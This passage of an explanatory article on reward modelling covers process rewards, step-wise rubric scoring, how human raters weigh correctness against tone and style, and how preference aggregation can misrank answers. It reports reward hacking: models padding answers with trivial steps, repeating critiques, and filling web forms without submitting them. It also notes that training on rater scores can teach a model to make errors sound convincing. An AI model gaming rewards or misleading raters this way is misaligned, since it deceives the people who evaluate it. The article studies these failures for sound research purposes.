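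One baseline trained the model on the outcome reward alone, and the other on a weighted sum of outcome and process rewards. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 49.9 per cent accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems with the outcome reward, 47.3 with the weighted sum and 51.7 with PROF. A smaller Llama model averaged 23.6 per cent with the outcome reward but only 15.7 with the weighted sum. With PROF, it reached 25.4 per cent when only correct answers were filtered, but 22.7 when both correct and incorrect answers were filtered.

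PROF had a modest effect on the reasoning. Claude found flawed reasoning in 6 per cent of the correct answers after training with PROF and in 8 per cent after training on outcomes alone. In a separate check on the untrained model's answers, discarding the half of the correct answers with the lowest step scores removed 66 per cent of the flawed ones. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50 per cent, so the PRM was only moderately good at identifying flawed reasoning.

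Both PROF and the rubric reward still apply one score to the whole answer. In about 1,000 solutions, Xie and colleagues found that 18.2 per cent of the steps in correct answers were wrong and would be rewarded anyway, while 49.9 per cent of the steps in wrong answers were right and would be penalised.

Their method scores each step separately. For each of 16,000 problems, GPT-5 writes several solutions, then compares the correct ones with the flawed ones to write a rubric. The rubric lists moves to make, errors to avoid and optional extras such as a cross-check. During training, a judge model identifies which items apply to an answer and at which step. Each step gains or loses points for those items, and the method compares its total with the totals for the same-numbered step in other answers to the problem. The outcome reward still affects the whole answer, but a step's rubric score affects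 only the words in that step.

The strongest baseline merged the rubric scores into one number per answer. Compared with this baseline, step-wise scoring raised average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems from 69.0 to 72.5 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 73.1 to 75.8 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter model. The evidence for better reasoning is weaker. On AIME 2025, 14 of 30 solutions had a correct answer and no wrong steps with step-wise scoring, against 10 of 29 with the baseline, and this difference could easily be due to chance.

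### Cost and disagreement

Step labels take a lot of human work. Lightman and colleagues' dataset has 800,000 of them for 12,000 problems, or about 67 per problem. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark for PRMs, three trained annotators with university degrees searched each solution for its first wrong step. The physicists in Yeadon and colleagues' study labelled only 174 of the 237 solutions because resources ran short.

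A cheaper method, which needs no human labels, lets a model finish an incomplete solution many times and scores the latest step by how often the result is correct. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) describes such scores as less open to exploitation than those of a trained PRM. But they measure a step's utility, so "take off 5" would get a perfect score. Ye and colleagues used the same measure, with eight completions per step, as part of their evidence that PROF improves reasoning.

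Rahman and colleagues instead had a language model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. The votes matched the researchers' own labels on 89 per cent of 788 steps, compared with 76 per cent for a single check. PRMs trained on these votes were slightly better at finding first errors than PRMs trained on checks made with an answer key. The researchers' explanation is that a checker with the key judges the steps by the result, which Yeadon and colleagues' experiment supports.

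A model trained with the best of these PRMs as its reward reached an average accuracy of 47.4 per cent on mathematics problems, compared with 43.9 per cent for an outcome reward. The PRM wrote out its reasons for judging each step, then gave a final verdict, which served as the reward. With a version that gave no reasons, accuracy was only 44.1 per cent, so most of the gain seems to come from the written explanations.

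In a pilot for the physics study, six annotators judged 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed on the final answer 93 per cent of the time and on whether there was any error 86 per cent of the time, but on the exact step where an error occurred only 43 per cent of the time. Most of the debate concerned exploratory reasoning, where a solution tries an approach and then abandons it. Under the final instructions, a false claim made while exploring counted as an error, but a sound, unsuccessful attempt did not.

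There is also no standard way to divide an answer into steps. Lee and Hockenmaier list splitting by sentence, splitting at blank lines and having a language model choose the divisions. Other methods split where the model was unsure how to continue, and Xie and colleagues have the policy number its own steps. The choice can change the score. If a rater treats C as a single step, that step is invalid and C scores zero. If the rater splits C at the semicolons, it has three steps and only the middle one is wrong, so two thirds are valid.

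### Valid shortcuts and padded answers

Answer B skips the division but makes no mistake. Under Zheng and colleagues' rules, if B had two steps and the reference solution four, B would lose three of its ten points for brevity alone. Their judge also compares steps with a list of necessary assertions, which can penalise a valid solution that takes another route. The judge agreed with human raters better when given only the final answer than when given the list (0.608 against 0.436 on a weighted kappa). PROF treats each new line as a new step and penalises one-step answers, so it would penalise the valid shortcut in B as much as the invalid one in C.

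Yeadon and colleagues avoided this by counting an omitted derivation as an error only if the next claim was false. Their rule protects B but lets a solution leave out the hard part. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the developer wants the steps for, since a reader who needs to check the answer needs more of them than one who only wants the result.

Rewards for steps can also encourage a model to write steps that raise its score but don't help solve the problem. If the reward is the average step score, a four-step solution with one error gets 0.75, and adding ten trivial but true steps raises this to 0.93. Summing log q has the opposite flaw, because every further step lowers the total. Rahman and colleagues found both padded solutions and solutions compressed into a single step. In Ye and colleagues' experiment with the weighted sum, the answers grew longer and more repetitive while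 accuracy fell below the level reached with the outcome reward.

The same thing happened when the model being trained was a judge. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the judge received a process reward for writing critiques that resembled human ones. Late in training, this reward rose while the outcome reward fell, because the judge had learned to repeat the same critique.

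Xie and colleagues blame merged rubric scores for a related problem, the model repeatedly rechecking and rewriting its steps. On AIME 2025, they classed 48.1 per cent of answers as looping after training with the merged score, against 26.5 per cent with step-wise scores. But 56.8 per cent of answers already met the same definition before training, so the merged score can't have caused all the looping. The number of self-correcting phrases is better evidence, since it rose from 0.9 per answer before training to 25.4 with the merged score and 14.8 with step-wise scores.

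One defence is to make the reward for steps depend on the result. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training problems, describes models that earned rewards for individual actions on web pages and kept filling in form fields without submitting the form. Rewarding steps only when the whole task succeeds stops this, but a model that never succeeds at first then gets no reward to learn from. The guide therefore recommends a softer condition early in training and a strict one once the model succeeds some of the time. For the train problem, the strict condition would stop A from earning points for its tidy but misguided steps. C would still meet the condition, and only a check of the inference would reveal that the 5 has no basis.

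## How raters weigh correctness against presentation

A verdict for answer A doesn't show whether the rater believed 45 km/h was correct or knew it was wrong and chose A anyway. Researchers have tried to distinguish these cases by running experiments and by asking raters for their reasons, and the two methods suggest different things about how much correctness counts.

### Which errors lower an overall score

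For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) hired two separate groups of crowd workers to judge 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four language models had written most of these texts, and people had written the rest. One group checked the texts for specific faults. The other group never saw the list of faults and rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important.

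The error checkers answered yes or no for ten types of error:

| Error type | The answer... |
|---|---|
| Harmful | is unsafe or likely to offend |
| Fluency | has mistakes in grammar or spelling |
| Scope | claims opinions or abilities that a chatbot lacks |
| Repetition | repeats itself |
| Refusal | turns down a reasonable request |
| Formatting | ignores a required format or length |
| Relevance | goes off topic |
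| Factuality | states something false |
| Inconsistency | misrepresents information in the request |
| Contradiction | contradicts itself |

The researchers then used a lasso regression to predict the overall scores from the errors. This method gives each error a weight, which is the expected drop in the score when that error is present, and sets the weight to zero if the error adds little to the prediction. Refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less.

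The four rarest error types, each occurring in fewer than 1 per cent of the texts, had a weight of zero. Fluency was one of them. These models rarely made grammatical mistakes, so the zero weight doesn't mean that people ignore bad grammar.

The low weight for factual errors could mean that the scorers didn't mind them much or that they seldom noticed them. A person who takes off two points for each false claim they notice, but notices only one in five, takes off an average of 0.4 points per false claim. The scorers had little reason to look anything up. The error checkers had instructions to use Wikipedia or Google, but the scorers only had to rate how happy they would be with the answer as users of the chatbot.

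### Errors that sound confident

In a second experiment, with 1,500 answers, Hosking and colleagues tested whether tone affects how many errors people notice. Hidden instructions made the models write cautiously, authoritatively, in simple words or in complex language. Crowd workers marked the errors as before. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Leaving out refusals, the two groups found factual errors in these shares of the answers:

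| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex, technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

For unaltered answers, crowd workers reported about a fifth as many factual errors as the researchers did. That fraction rose to more than half for cautious answers and fell to less than a tenth for authoritative ones. The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, although the researchers found more errors there than in the cautious or unaltered answers. Complex language had no comparable effect on the error rates that crowd workers reported.

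The researchers' own rates are rough. If they divided the 300 examples evenly among the five instructions, each rate comes from about 60 answers, and the difference between 12.5 and 24.6 per cent is only seven or eight answers. They also knew what they were testing and concede that their labels aren't strictly unbiased. But neither problem is likely to explain a gap as large as 2.2 to 24.6 per cent.

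A third group of crowd workers rated how assertive and how complex the answers were. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, and complexity at 0.53. The researchers point out that assertiveness may raise quality ratings, or good answers may strike people as more assertive. Some cautious answers were also worse in substance. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model told to be cautious wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin. Still, a developer who trains a model on such scores may teach it to make its errors more convincing.

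The models date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones probably make fewer such errors. But the effect of tone depends on the reader, so better models won't necessarily remove it. The other finding, that factual errors have little effect on ratings, has changed more in later datasets.

### Why a correlation is not a weight

In the first HelpSteer dataset, helpfulness, the form's overall score, had a correlation of 0.85 with correctness and 0.63 with coherence. Wang and colleagues report 0.94 and 0.50 for HelpSteer2. These correlations alone do not show that raters care most about correctness or that they have come to care less about coherence.

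But a correlation also depends on how much a criterion varies. If every answer were perfectly coherent, coherence couldn't predict anything, even if raters would reject any incoherent answer. Nearly all the answers in HelpSteer2 are coherent, and Wang and colleagues explain the lower correlation this way.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that helpfulness is just correctness plus coherence, so that a point on either counts the same, and that the two vary independently. Then

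correlation of correctness with helpfulness = SD(correctness) / √(SD(correctness)² + SD(coherence)²)

where SD is the standard deviation, and the formula for coherence has SD(coherence) on top. In the first dataset, the standard deviations were 0.99 for correctness and 0.77 for coherence. In HelpSteer2 they were 1.27 and 0.65. The formula then gives:

| | Correctness, HelpSteer | Coherence, HelpSteer | Correctness, HelpSteer2 | Coherence, HelpSteer2 |
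|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported correlation | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| If both count equally | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

Equal weights reproduce most of the difference between the criteria and nearly all of the change between the datasets, so the raters' priorities may not have changed.

This doesn't show that the weights are equal, because they also depend on how strongly correctness and coherence correlate with each other. HelpSteer2's published correlations with helpfulness allow that correlation to be as low as 0.18, in which case a point of coherence would add three quarters as much to helpfulness as a point of correctness. They also allow it to be 0.53, in which case a point of coherence would add nothing.

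The 0.94 may also be too high. Correctness, which includes completeness here, overlaps with helpfulness, and the same person gave both scores. A rater who finds an answer helpful may be inclined to call it correct as well.

### The reasons raters write down

Developers can also ask raters to explain their choices. Wang and colleagues had a language model sort the written explanations in HelpSteer2-Preference by topic. Correctness or completeness came up in 61.4 per cent of them, and coherence or clarity in 30.3 per cent. Under a more detailed list of topics, 38.0 per cent mentioned how well the answers were written, 16.0 per cent their truthfulness and only 9.8 per cent whether they were logically sound. How authoritative an answer sounded came up in 0.3 per cent.

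Wang and colleagues take the rarity of style among raters' stated reasons as a sign that their guidance to focus on substance worked. The guidance put following the request first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and raters were to search the internet when unsure. This probably made correctness count for more than it did among Hosking and colleagues' scorers, who had no such guidance. But raters could also learn from the guidance which reasons were acceptable, so a rater who chose an answer for its graceful sentences had an incentive to give a different reason.

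Raters seem to show more interest in presentation in the successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 raters, including specialists in science and programming. Keywords for correctness appeared in 49.4 per cent of the raters' explanations and keywords for coherence in 49.5 per cent. On science and mathematics questions, the figures were 62.4 per cent for correctness and 56.5 per cent for coherence.

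This is weak evidence of a trend because the counting method is imprecise. The keywords for coherence include "relevant", "format" and "list", which may not refer to clarity. The same kind of count also gives very different figures for correctness words in HelpSteer2-Preference, 12.9 per cent in the 2024 paper and 67.7 per cent in the 2025 paper.

Even an honest explanation can leave out what influenced the rater. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second answer won 41.6 per cent of comparisons and the first 36.5 per cent. Stronger models may have written more of the second answers, but raters may also favour what they read last, and few would give that as their reason. Tone could work in the same way. A rater convinced by an answer's assured tone will write that the answer is accurate, and this will be counted as a judgement of correctness. The fact that only 0.3 per cent mention an authoritative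 tone is therefore not evidence against the effect that Hosking and colleagues found.

### How one impression colours several scores

Even when raters score each criterion separately, the scores may not be independent. In the halo effect, which psychologists have studied since Thorndike's 1920 work, an overall impression or one striking quality influences the scores for other qualities. A rater who enjoys an answer's prose might give its logic a 3 instead of a 1.

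Hosking and colleagues found signs of this in answers they had included as attention checks. A model had written each of these answers in response to a different request. Such an answer deserves a low mark for relevance, but there is no reason for it to contain more false statements than the model's other answers. Crowd workers reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the mismatched answers, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. They didn't report more repetition or worse formatting. The researchers suspect that people form a first impression and then look for faults that fit it.

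A high correlation between two scores isn't enough to establish a halo effect, because someone who reasons well may also write well. Researchers also need to estimate what the scores would be without the halo effect. To do this, Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, had crowd workers rate texts on coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality, one criterion at a time. A second group, which included some of the same workers, rated the texts on all five criteria at once. The texts were 50 restaurant reviews and 36 job profiles, all written by people.

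If raters let one impression guide all five scores, the scores for a text should lie closer together. The average variance across criteria did fall, from 0.538 to 0.338 (37 per cent) for reviews and from 0.558 to 0.404 (28 per cent) for profiles.

Some of this fall may have other causes. Raters who scored everything at once avoided the ends of the scale, and their scores also varied less from one text to another (by 21 and 11 per cent). They earned half as much per score, which may have encouraged them to hurry. The study had no criterion for factual correctness, so it can't show whether good style makes false statements look true.

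Ito and Kashima tried to correct the scores afterwards. Their statistical model assumes that each rater forms an impression of a text, which raises or lowers all of that rater's scores for it. The full version improved the estimates of a review's general quality with both five and ten raters. The improvement was less consistent for profiles, and estimates for single criteria sometimes got worse.

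Judge models can show a halo effect too. In the preprint *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judge models score 2,377 student essays. To measure halo, Sunkavalli predicted each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the criterion's difficulty, then calculated the residual, which is the difference between the actual and predicted scores. If a judge's residuals on several criteria rise and fall together, an impression of the essay may be influencing all of those scores. The halo figure is the average correlation between these residuals.

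On essays from a Brazilian school-leaving exam, the judge models averaged 0.26. Trained human raters of American essays averaged 0.15, so the judges seemed worse. Sunkavalli then had the judges score American essays on the same criteria as the human raters, and the result reversed:

| | Judge models (median) | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| First set of essays | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second set of essays | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

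The human raters' halo figures were between 0 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed their scores alone, but rose to between 0.36 and 0.59 when the same statistical model also covered the judges. Sunkavalli therefore warns against comparing halo figures from studies that use different criteria or calculations, and leaves open whether judges or people show a stronger halo effect.

Comparisons under the same conditions are more informative. Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges score each criterion in a separate request. Their median halo figure fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. Because the essays were the same, this is reasonable evidence that separate requests help, though Sunkavalli added the test after the planned study.

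When an older judge model scored several criteria in a single request, two of its scores were almost perfectly correlated. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, asked a 2023 version of GPT-4 to score news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order. Consistency means factual agreement with the article, so it is a form of correctness. The correlation between coherence and consistency scores was 0.98 for GPT-4 and 0.32 for human experts. The experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 for consistency, which keeps their correlation low for the same reason as in HelpSteer2. Even so, GPT-4's consistency scores added almost no information to its coherence scores.

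This is probably because a language model writes its scores one after another, and each score depends on the text before it. In a test with GPT-3.5, the model's coherence scores agreed less well with the experts' when it gave them third or fourth than when it gave them first.

### Little time and selective agreement

Checking facts takes longer than noticing style, so raters in a hurry may rely on style. Pay gives a rough idea of how much time raters have. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.30 to score a pair of answers and £0.60 to check a pair for errors. The median worker earned more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker must have spent less than a minute and a half scoring two answers, or less than three minutes checking them. That is enough time to work out the train's speed, but probably not to verify every step of a how-to guide. The researchers didn't vary the time, so their results don't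 show how much extra time would help.

People agree less about factual errors than about obvious faults such as refusals. When Hosking and colleagues had people check answers for errors, the checkers' agreement was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals, where 1 is perfect agreement.

As with the HelpSteer2 scores, filtering raised rater agreement in HelpSteer2-Preference from 0.49 for the raw verdicts to 0.88 in the finished dataset. Wang and colleagues dropped outlying verdicts and ties, and removed any pair whose three closest verdicts spanned more than two points on the scale from −3 to 3.

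The procedure removes careless ratings, but it could also remove useful conflicts between criteria. Suppose one rater works out the sum and marks B as much better than A (3), while two others believe A and mark it as better (−2 each). The ratings differ by five points, so the procedure removes the pair. If all three believe A and give the same rating, the procedure keeps the pair even though they chose the wrong answer.

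### Three ways to arrive at answer A

A rater can choose A out of a preference for good writing, because of an oversight, or because A's confidence seemed to be a sign that it was right. Each calls for a different remedy:

| Why the rater chose A | What the rater thinks of 45 km/h | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Values the explanation more than the result | It is wrong | State that correctness takes priority |
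| Missed the error | It looked plausible, or the rater never checked | Provide an answer key, more time or a more expert rater |
| Took confidence as evidence | It must be right, since the answer sounds so sure | Have someone check the argument without its tone |

A developer can find out which explanation applies by asking raters for the train's speed after they give their verdict. Suppose 70 of 100 raters choose A, and 20 of these then give the speed as 40 km/h. Some of the 20 may have worked out the speed only when asked, so the developer should let all 20 change their verdict. Those who stay with A prefer it despite the error.

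The other 50 believe 45 is right. To estimate how many of them the confident tone persuaded, the developer can show the same reasoning in hesitant wording to 100 new raters. If 30 of the new raters believe 45 is right, confident wording accounts for about 20 of the original 50, and the other 30 would have missed the error anyway.

The crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study probably missed errors more often than they noticed and tolerated them, so a rule to put correctness first would have helped little. Even in cautious answers, they reported little more than half as many factual errors as the researchers did.

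Asking raters to look for errors before they give an overall score may help. Hosking and colleagues' error checkers also gave overall scores, and their scores tracked nearly every type of error more closely than the scorers' ratings did. The checkers may have judged more carefully, or they may only have given more weight to the listed errors. Giving raters an answer key is more direct, though it can lead them to check the result and neglect the steps, as happened with the judge models in the physics study.

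Adding raters helps only with a suitable rule for combining their judgments. If three raters each independently notice 20% of errors, a majority vote catches about 10%, fewer than one rater alone. Sending an answer for closer checking whenever any rater objects would catch about half. This works less well if a confident tone misleads all three, because they will then tend to miss the same errors.

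A developer could counter the effect of tone by having an editor or a language model rewrite both answers in the same plain style. One rater would check the arguments in the rewritten answers, and another would judge the clarity and fluency of the originals. The rewrites must keep every claim, including the false ones. Hosking and colleagues' cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. A plain version of A that left out the step about averaging would hide the mistake the rater was supposed to find.

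## What one reward score learns from conflicting ratings

A reward model fits a single reward to all the raters' ratings, without a record of who gave which, even when the raters weigh the criteria differently.

### Two groups of raters and one reward

Suppose that 60 per cent of raters care mostly about the argument and 40 per cent mostly about the presentation. Call them logic raters and style raters. Both groups agree on the scores that A and B deserve and differ only in their weights. (The weights are made up, since the evidence on real raters is too rough to supply any.)

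| Criterion | Logic raters' weight | Style raters' weight | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical correctness | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1 | 4 |
| Reasoning steps | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2 | 3 |
| Clarity | 0.15 | 0.30 | 4 | 2 |
| Fluency | 0.15 | 0.40 | 4 | 2 |

For logic raters, the weighted sums are

A = 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.15 × 4 = 2.2

B = 0.4 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.15 × 2 = 3.1

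and for style raters

A = 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.3

B = 0.1 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.4

Logic raters therefore favour B by 0.9, and style raters favour A by 0.9. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer with a lead of 0.9 wins 71.1 per cent of comparisons. B's share of all the comparisons is

0.6 × 0.711 + 0.4 × 0.289 = 0.542

To reproduce this share, the reward model gives B a lead of ln(0.542 / 0.458) = 0.17. This is close to the 0.18 by which a rater with everyone's average weights would favour B. But the model scores the two answers as nearly equal, even though every rater clearly prefers one of them.

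The calculation also assumes that both groups vote equally consistently. Since polish is easier to notice than an error, style raters may be surer of their choice. Suppose they are three times as decisive, meaning that a lead of 0.9 affects their votes as a lead of 2.7 would affect a logic rater's. They then pick A 93.7 per cent of the time, and B's share falls to

0.6 × 0.711 + 0.4 × 0.063 = 0.452

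If style raters always vote for A, B's share of the votes is 0.6 × 0.711 = 0.427. The learned reward is therefore higher for A, the wrong answer, even though 60 per cent of raters prefer B.

| Style raters | B's share of wins | B's lead in the learned reward | Share of logic raters that B needs to lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As decisive as logic raters | 54% | 0.17 | over 50% |
| Three times as decisive | 45% | −0.19 | over 67% |
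| Always vote for A | 43% | −0.30 | over 70% |

Whether this result is a mistake depends on why the style raters are so decisive. If they really care three times as much, A leads by 0.54 on average (0.4 × 2.7 − 0.6 × 0.9), and a developer who counts strength of feeling should accept A. If they are decisive only because polish is easy to see, the reward favours whatever is easiest to judge. The votes are identical in both cases, so they can't settle which explanation is right. More generally, *BA-DPO* (2026), which presents a method for correcting raters' biases, notes that preference data determine those biases only up to an amount common to all of them. Developers have to specify which features of an answer count as quality and which as bias.

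A developer who records which rater gave each verdict can at least fit the two groups separately and see that they disagree. But a split vote doesn't prove that such groups exist, because some raters may have no stable preference, as Ghafouri and colleagues warn. These raters pull B's share towards 50 per cent if they choose at random, but add to the votes for A if they go by whatever strikes them first.

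### How other answers change the result

Real preference data covers many answers, and the reward has to fit all the comparisons at once. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which answers rank highest as a result. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's verdict but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater was or which criterion they had in mind.

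They proved that, with hidden context, a Bradley-Terry reward ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, and that the reward model can assign any reward to any answer.

At the best fit, the total number of wins the model predicts for an answer across all its opponents equals the number in the data, apart from a small correction if the developer penalises large rewards. Predicted wins rise with the reward, so the answer that wins more often overall gets the higher reward.

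With two answers, the Borda count simply follows the majority of votes. A third answer can change the order of the first two. Take answer C, which reaches 40 km/h by taking an unexplained 5 off the mean, and give it 1 for logical correctness, 2 for steps, 3 for clarity and 3 for fluency. Logic raters value it at 1.9 and style raters at 2.6. If everyone now votes strictly by preference, logic raters rank the answers B, A, C and style raters rank them A, C, B:

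| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| B | 60% | | 60% | 60% |
| C | 0% | 40% | | 20% |

The fitted reward ranks A first because every rater prefers it to C. It puts A ahead of B by 0.31 and predicts that A will win 58 per cent of their comparisons, but A wins only 40 per cent. Using ratings instead of comparisons would have put B ahead of A, since B's average value across all raters is 2.82 and A's is 2.64.

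The two methods differ because the Borda count uses only where each rater ranks an answer. Style raters rank B last, which counts fully against it even though they value it only 0.2 less than C. If raters are less certain when answers are close in value, their votes partly reflect the size of these gaps. With the uncertainty from the first calculation, in which both groups were equally decisive, B stays ahead of A, averaging 59 per cent to A's 53.

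Siththaranjan and colleagues show that comparisons and average ratings rank answers in the same order if raters differ from the average at random, with the same distribution for every answer. Outside such cases, no method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons, however many there are. Their example is a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would prefer not to read about a grant for poorer students, so the reward model learns to favor answers that leave it out, although the few who need the grant would gain far more from reading about it than the others would lose.

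In practice, developers compare only a few answers to each question, and a reward model can't give every answer an arbitrary reward. The theorem is therefore best read as describing the direction in which training tends to move rewards.

### Learning how much raters disagree

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to return a range of scores for each answer. In the simpler version of this method, distributional preference learning, each answer has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

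P(A beats B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A split vote can mean that two answers have similar means or that at least one has a large σ. Other comparisons help to separate these explanations, because an answer that divides raters will sometimes lose even to poor ones. In a second version, the model assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores.

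The researchers tested both versions on a dataset from Anthropic in which raters had judged half of the pairs of answers by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They didn't tell the model which half a pair came from. They measured r², the share of the variation in scores that the text of the answers explains. For the simpler version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness half and 0.77 for the harmlessness half, but 0.53 for the combined data. A developer could take a drop like this as a sign that ratings mix incompatible criteria, even if nobody recorded which criterion each rater used.

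The spread can also change which answer scores higher. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25.1 per cent of the time. The distributional models did worse when they scored answers by their averages (30.5 and 32.1 per cent). When the researchers scored each answer by the bottom 1 per cent of its range, the rates fell to 20.3 and 13.4 per cent, but the models were about two points less accurate than the ordinary model at predicting which answer raters had found more helpful.

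If style raters make up 60 per cent of the raters in the train problem, A has the higher average value, 2.86 against 2.68. But the groups disagree more about A, whose standard deviation is 0.54 against B's 0.34. The bottom 1 per cent of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. That cutoff is 1.61 for A and 1.88 for B, so B has the higher cautious score.

This rule favours answers that few raters object to, whether or not they are correct. It helps when some raters spot an error that most miss, because their objections widen the range of ratings. But it does not penalise an error that no rater notices, and it lowers the score of a correct answer that surprises many raters.

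### Raters who vote tactically

The Borda count gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example with three answers, the logic raters want B to win, but A comes first. They can change this by voting for C over A, against their own opinion. If all of them do so, A's average falls from 70 to 40 per cent, C's rises to 50 and B wins with 60. B wins even if only slightly more than a fifth of all raters do this.

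Here the false votes help the right answer, but style raters could use the same method against it. Most paid raters probably have little reason to try, since they don't know which other answers are in the data and may never use the finished model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) links the danger to raters who understand how developers combine the votes. Users who rate a product they depend on have more at stake. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) gives the example of navigation apps such as Waze, which continuously collect feedback on traffic and routes. It finds that existing methods for weighting contributors mostly assume the contributors are honest.

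In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) asked what is lost by removing raters' incentive to vote falsely. In their model, each of k raters has a private set of weights and votes to bring the trained policy closer to those weights. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by voting according to false weights, whatever the others do. The goal is a policy with the highest average value to the raters.

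They show that existing methods aren't strategyproof and that, in the worst case, one dishonest rater can destroy nearly all of the achievable value by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. But a strictly strategyproof method also does badly in the worst case. With k raters, it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average. The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options.

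The researchers therefore settle for a method that leaves raters only a small incentive to lie. It estimates each rater's weights separately, then takes the median weight for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data.

Exaggeration affects a median less than an average. Suppose six logic raters and four style raters give fluency an average weight of 0.25. If one style rater starts voting for the more fluent answer every time, that rater's fitted weight rises from 0.4 to 4. The average rises to 0.61, which turns B's lead of 0.18 into a lead of 0.54 for A. The median stays at 0.15. However, the medians for all four criteria equal the logic raters' weights, so B leads by 0.9 and the style raters have no influence, even when they vote honestly.

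Leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantee has two parts:

gain from misreporting ≤ κ √(d/n)

loss of average value ≤ √(d/k) + κ* k √(d/n)

Here d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons from each rater. κ shrinks as a rater's comparisons better cover everything the policy might write. κ* measures the same coverage for the best policy only, using the largest value for any rater. More raters reduce the first term of the loss but increase the second. A developer who doubles the number of raters needs four times as many comparisons from each to hold the second term steady, but many datasets have only a few comparisons per rater.

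The guarantee also assumes that the policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. This is doubtful when criteria conflict, since adding steps to an answer may make it harder to follow.

### When the reward overrules every rater

A reward model should at least rank answer A above answer B if every rater does. Economists call this requirement Pareto optimality, and the Borda count meets it. If every rater prefers A to B, then any rater who prefers B to some third answer also prefers A to that answer, so A wins more often.

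But the theorem about the Borda count assumes that the reward model can give each answer any reward. A real reward model has to calculate the reward from features of the text. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and every rater also ranks answers by some weighted sum of them. They proved that training with the standard Bradley-Terry loss can then produce a reward that ranks answer B above answer A even though every rater prefers A. The same is true of every nontrivial convex loss that never falls as the model's error grows, even when every rater ranks all the answers.

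Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how this can happen with an example that needs only one rater. With numbers filled in, the rater gives validity a weight of 1 and fluency a weight of 0.2, and compares a plain answer with two variants. The polished one is a full point more fluent. The sounder one is a tenth of a point more valid and a tenth of a point less fluent. The model may choose any two weights whose squares add up to 1, which works like a fixed budget:

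| Answer | Fluency | Validity | Value to the rater | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Sounder | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best fit puts almost all the available weight on fluency, with weights of about 1.00 for fluency and 0.06 for validity. The polished answer differs greatly in fluency from the other two, so a high fluency weight sharply reduces the loss on both comparisons that involve it. The sounder and plain answers are so similar that ranking them in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the loss. The reward is therefore higher for the plain answer than for the sounder one, which is the opposite of the only rater's ranking.

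Ordinary training has no such limit, but disagreement between raters has a similar effect. If some raters prefer one answer and some the other, the loss heavily penalizes a large difference in reward for the votes it contradicts. This limits how large the weights can grow.

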